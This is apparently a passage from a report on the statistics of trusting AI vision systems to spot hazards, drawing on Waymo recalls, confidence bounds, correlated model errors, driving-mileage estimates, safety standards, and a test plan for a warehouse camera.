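NHTSA hasn't finished its investigation and hasn't concluded that there is a defect. In a July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asks Tesla how well the system detects and classifies objects in fog, smoke and glare. It also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in 2021.

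More sensors wouldn't necessarily have prevented the failures behind a Waymo recall in July 2026. The recall covered 3,871 driving systems that could drive on freeways without a human driver. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, its cars failed to recognize signs for closed ramps six times in Phoenix in April and drove past them into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

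Lidar detects cones easily, and a car can physically fit between two of them, but a row of cones means the lane is closed. These events are therefore the best real example of failing to understand an arrangement of objects, the same kind of mistake that models made with contextual hazards in homes and factories. However, the report attributes the events to failing to recognize the construction zone "and/or" giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, so in some of them the cars may have recognized the cones and driven through anyway. The report also doesn't mention whether a VLM was involved.

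Waymo's remedy was to improve the recognition of construction zones and to make the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one. The second change doesn't depend on perfect recognition, but it works only if the system registers its own uncertainty, an ability that the FSD crashes call into question.

Two other Waymo recalls concern what the car did after perceiving a hazard, although they look like perception failures. The NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that were stopping or had stopped for a school bus, then moved off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit that detected flood water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. A chatbot makes the same kind of mistake when it correctly identifies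 burning oil and then recommends pouring water on it. Waymo's first remedy for the flooding problem was to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places where flooding was more likely.

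## What evidence would justify relying on a model to see danger?

The faults behind Waymo's recalls appeared on public roads, after the cars had passed the company's own checks. A benchmark is a much weaker check. Many hazard tests have only a few hundred images, as many as a camera system processing one image a second would handle in minutes. A model could therefore get a perfect score and still have an error rate that would be unacceptable in use.

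### What 200 correct answers prove

Suppose a model judges 200 images and gets them all right. If its true error rate is *p* and its errors are independent, the probability of this result is

(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰

A model with a 1% error rate would have a 13% chance of a perfect score, so a perfect score doesn't rule out that rate. At 1.5%, the chance falls to about 5%. The perfect score therefore puts the error rate below about 1.5% with 95% confidence, meaning that a model with a higher rate would make a mistake in at least 95% of such tests.

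If a model answers *n* questions without error, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

At an error rate of 1.5%, a camera that judges one image a second would make 54 errors an hour. The true number could be much lower, but a test of 200 images is too small to show that. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million independent judgements without an error. Even then, a camera running continuously could make up to about 32 errors a year.

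The rule applies separately to misses and false alarms. If 100 of the 200 images show hazards, the upper bound on each rate is still 3% after a perfect score. Mistakes raise the bound. GPT-4o missed 2 of VERI's 100 emergencies, so its true miss rate could be about 6%. These bounds also assume that the test images are a random sample of the scenes the camera will capture, which VERI's aren't.

### Why a long video is a small sample

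A video camera recording 25 frames a second collects three million images in 33 hours, but they are not three million independent tests. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, so errors tend to recur from one to the next.

*The missing link* (2021), a paper on how to argue that a vehicle's perception is safe, distinguishes two causes of error. Errors caused by rain interfering with a sensor can be independent from one frame to the next, given that it is raining, whereas an oncoming car with a poorly reflecting surface stays hard to locate in every frame.

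A standard formula estimates how many independent frames a video is worth. If a test has *n* frames in clips of *m* frames each, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same clip, then

effective number of frames = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If a test set has 10 clips of 300 frames each, and the correlation between frames in the same clip is 0.9 (an invented figure), the 3,000 frames are worth about 11 independent ones. A perfect score would bound the error rate below 0.1% if all 3,000 frames were independent, but with only 11 independent frames the bound is about 24%.

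Runs of errors also matter because they cause the accidents. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped car. The moving car's tracker drops the stopped car after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector's miss rate is 5% per frame, the crash risk depends on how the misses are distributed. If they are independent across frames, the chance that any given 14 frames are all misses is 0.05¹⁴, which is practically zero. If the detector instead misses the same 5% of cars in every frame, one approach in 20 ends in a crash.

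Simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) gave a similar result. Detecting the vehicle ahead in more frames reduced collisions only until it was detected in about 75% of them. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. A tester should therefore count hazards rather than frames, and record how long the model failed to detect each one.

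### Two monitors that miss the same hazards

A second model looks like a cheap way to catch the first one's misses. How much it helps depends on how many misses they share:

share of hazards that both miss = first model's miss rate × share of those misses that the second model also misses

If two models each miss 5% of hazards and their misses are independent, 0.25% of hazards (5% × 5%) get past both, so adding the second model divides the misses by 20. If the second model also misses half of the hazards the first one misses, 2.5% (5% × 50%) get past both, and adding it only halves the misses.

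The results on VERI suggest that shared errors are common. All 17 models raised a false alarm about the same seven safe scenes. Their average false alarm rate was 61%, so if their errors were independent, the expected number of such scenes would be at most 100 × 0.61¹⁷, or about 0.02. Although these are false alarms, a picture of real danger that is hard for one model is probably hard for others too. Confident shared mistakes may be rarer. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* found only 11 questions across three benchmarks on which three independently trained models gave the same confident wrong answer while ignoring the picture.

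Having more models vote on an answer helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, tested 17 VLMs from eight families on three sets of questions about pictures, and calculated that they were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5 to 6.5% of the questions, shared errors made the majority wrong even though the best model was right.

Asking the same model twice catches fewer errors than asking a different model. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) had models give the position of a click, and a second call to the same model repeated 64 to 83% of the errors. GPT-6.1 made 23 errors on 260 items. A second call to GPT-6.1 disagreed with 4 of them, while a different model disagreed with 14. The different model caught more partly because it disagreed more often in general. When both methods accepted 93.1% of the answers, the different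 model caught 9 errors and the second call caught 6.

*Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports that errors correlate weakly between VLMs with different architectures and strongly between VLMs with the same architecture, which favors choosing a second model from another family. But two studies of language models suggest that this will help less as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors became more alike as capability rose. Neither result comes from hazard images, so an operator would have to measure how often both models miss the same hazards in their own scenes. That takes many hazards, because in a test with 300, the first model would miss about 15, which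 is too few for a good estimate of how often the second model misses the same ones.

A second monitor also adds false alarms. If each monitor has a false alarm rate of 10%, their false alarms are independent, and either one can alert the staff, the combined rate is 19%. Requiring both to agree would reduce false alarms but miss every hazard that either one missed.

### How far would a car have to drive?

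*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, applied the same statistics to automated cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

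The fleet must drive more miles if it has to do more than match human drivers. The table gives the miles needed at 95% confidence, and the last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

| What the miles have to demonstrate | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
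| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind use a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This hardly affects the estimate of 11 billion miles, because the fleet would have about 99 deaths over that distance. It matters more for a very safe fleet, such as one with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers. For that fleet, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 177 million miles, which is less than the fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it is as safe as human drivers. The formula is unreliable there because the expected number of deaths is less than one.

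A December 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, makes the more basic objection that people take precautions before they build a car, so the useful question is how much the miles driven add to the confidence they already had. This reasoning is more realistic, but it works best when engineers can explain why a component should be reliable. Nobody can derive a VLM's miss rate from its design, so its developers start with less confidence.

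Waymo now publishes a record long enough for some of these comparisons. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 0.21 for the same areas. It also publishes confidence intervals and downloadable data. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, covered about 50 million of Waymo's earlier miles. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than for human drivers. Other companies don't have to disclose their mileage, so outsiders can't easily check them in the same way.

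Waymo's 271 million miles is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and it uses a national fatality rate that includes highways. Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyze fatal crashes separately, as Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* points out.

The record also combines many versions of the software. Waymo added about 50 million miles in the last quarter. At that pace, a fleet running only one new version would drive 14 million miles in less than four weeks. If no serious-injury crash occurred in those miles, they could demonstrate a serious-injury rate below the human benchmark (3 / 0.21). Reaching 275 million miles would take more than 16 months, and Waymo would probably have changed the software by then.

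Averages can also hide rare failures. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that such dashboards can play down unusual cases, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). This matters especially for a VLM that interprets burning vehicles and hand signals, because nearly all of the 271 million miles involved neither. Waymo itself uses a safety case, not the crash record, to decide before a release whether it is safe enough.

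### What the standards ask for

Traditional safety engineering for cars deals largely with faults, such as a broken wire or a failed chip, which the ISO 26262 series covers. But a model can miss a pedestrian even when every part works as designed. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards of this kind, which come from what it calls functional insufficiencies in the specification or in performance.

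Uber's software accounted for pedestrians only near crosswalks, an example of an insufficient specification. A model that overlooks a pedestrian in glare has insufficient performance. The standard's table of contents, published by ISO, indicates that developers who follow it have to evaluate the remaining risk, recommend whether to release the system, and keep watching for problems in operation.

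ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends this to AI. It covers risks from insufficient outputs of AI elements, and from systematic errors and random hardware errors. It also describes properties that developers can use to argue that the remaining risk isn't unreasonable. A 2024 draft from ISO has sections on training data, metrics and threshold design. ISO has marked both documents for revision.

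UL 4600 calls for a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. For a VLM, one claim might be that the model misses no more than 1% of blocked exits in a particular building. A reviewer can then assess whether the evidence supports that claim, for example by checking whether the 300 test images came from 300 different occasions or from three videos.

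The 1% limit does not come from UL 4600, which, according to UL, defines no pass/fail criteria and sets no acceptable level of risk. The scope clause, in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, describes the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. A company can therefore follow the standard and still choose a limit that others consider too lax, but it has to put the limit and its reasons in writing.

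The ISO documents apply to road vehicles, and UL 4600 applies to autonomous products that operate without human supervision, so none of the three was written for a fixed camera in a warehouse. Their method still works for such a camera. The operator identifies what could go wrong, sets limits, collects evidence and keeps checking.

### A test plan for a warehouse camera

Suppose a warehouse wants a VLM to watch one area for 16 hours a day and alert staff to hazards. The numbers in this plan are invented, and a real site would have to choose its own.

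The first job is to define each hazard so precisely that two people would label the same picture the same way.

| Hazard | What counts | Harmless lookalike | Alert needed within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a forklift's path | Anyone on foot less than 5 meters in front of a moving forklift | A driver standing beside a parked forklift | 1 second |
| Unstable load | A pallet that sticks out more than 20 cm from its shelf | Loose plastic film hanging from a secure pallet | 5 minutes |
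| Spill | Liquid on a walkway | A dry, shiny floor | 5 minutes |
| Blocked exit | Goods left in front of a fire door | A cart passing the door | 10 minutes |

The deadlines already rule out using a VLM for one of the four hazards. Pu and colleagues' system for monitoring robots had an average delay of 3.1 seconds, during which a forklift at 10 km/h travels almost 9 meters. The warehouse should detect that hazard with a distance sensor that can stop the forklift, and use the VLM for the other three. One image a minute is enough for those, or 960 a day.

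Next, the system runs for four weeks, across all shifts, without alerting anyone. This produces 26,880 images with hazards at their real base rate. People have to look through all of them without seeing the model's answers. If they checked only the images that the model flagged, they could measure its precision but would not find the hazards it missed. At two seconds an image, one pass takes about 15 hours. A second person should independently label a random sample. Scenes on which the two labels differ should stay in the results as a separate group, because such scenes will also occur in use.

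Four weeks of ordinary work won't contain many hazards. Two a day would make 56, counting a spill that lasts 20 minutes as one hazard. Staff can stage more by closing an aisle and pouring water on the floor or placing empty boxes at the edge of a shelf. They should vary the place, the lighting and the objects, and report staged hazards separately because these may be easier to see than real ones.

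The number of hazards needed depends on the limit and on how many misses the test allows:

| Misses in the test | Hazards needed to bound the miss rate below 5% | Hazards needed to bound it below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 300 |
| 1 | 95 | 475 |
| 2 | 126 | 630 |
| 5 | 210 | 1,050 |

The smallest test is often a poor choice. A model with a true miss rate of 1% is well within a 5% limit, but it has only a 55% chance of catching all 60 hazards. With 210 hazards and five misses allowed, it would pass about 98% of the time. The warehouse has to choose the row before it sees any results, because the 95% confidence no longer holds if it keeps adding hazards until the model passes.

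For false alarms, a daily limit is easier to understand than a percentage. If staff will tolerate two a day, the model passes if it raises 43 or fewer in the four weeks, which bounds the average below two a day. This bound assumes the false alarms are independent. If sunlight on the floor causes one every afternoon, the count could rise sharply in a sunnier month, so the team should look at when false alarms occur as well as how many.

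Ordinary footage may contain few difficult scenes, so the plan adds three more tests:

- **Lookalikes.** Staff photograph 100 pairs from the same camera, such as a wet floor and a shiny dry one. The model gets credit only if it judges both pictures correctly. These results stay out of the daily false alarm rate, because lookalikes are much more common in the test than in the warehouse.
- **Degraded images.** The team adds dust, glare, darkness and blur in steps, until people can no longer tell whether there is a hazard. At that point the model should report that it can't see, which alerts someone to clean the lens. The team also counts how often it gives this answer for clear pictures.
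- **Missing images.** The team sends the usual prompt 300 times with no picture or a black one. Any verdict of "safe" or "hazard" is a failure. Ordinary software should detect a dead or frozen camera as well, since a frozen picture of a tidy aisle looks fine.

If the model passes, the warehouse can switch on the alerts for a trial period while keeping its usual inspections. Safety now also depends on how staff respond. If the camera catches 95% of hazards and staff respond in time to 90% of the alerts, the two together deal with only 85.5% of hazards. Staging a few unannounced hazards would measure this combined rate directly and show whether staff have started to ignore alerts or to rely on the camera instead of looking.

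The results apply only to the version tested, with its prompt, image size and camera position. With a closed model, the warehouse should request a dated version and send it the same 50 images every day to detect unannounced changes. After any known change, it should run both versions on the full test set and examine the hazards on which they differ. Suppose the new version misses five hazards that the old one caught, and catches none that the old one missed. If the two were equally good, the chance that all five differences would favor the old version is 1 in 32. The team also needs some new scenes each time, because it will have adjusted the prompt to suit the old ones.

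The old version should stay in use until the new one passes its tests. If the developer shuts down the old version before then, the alerts have to be turned off, and someone has to walk the aisles more often until the tests are finished.
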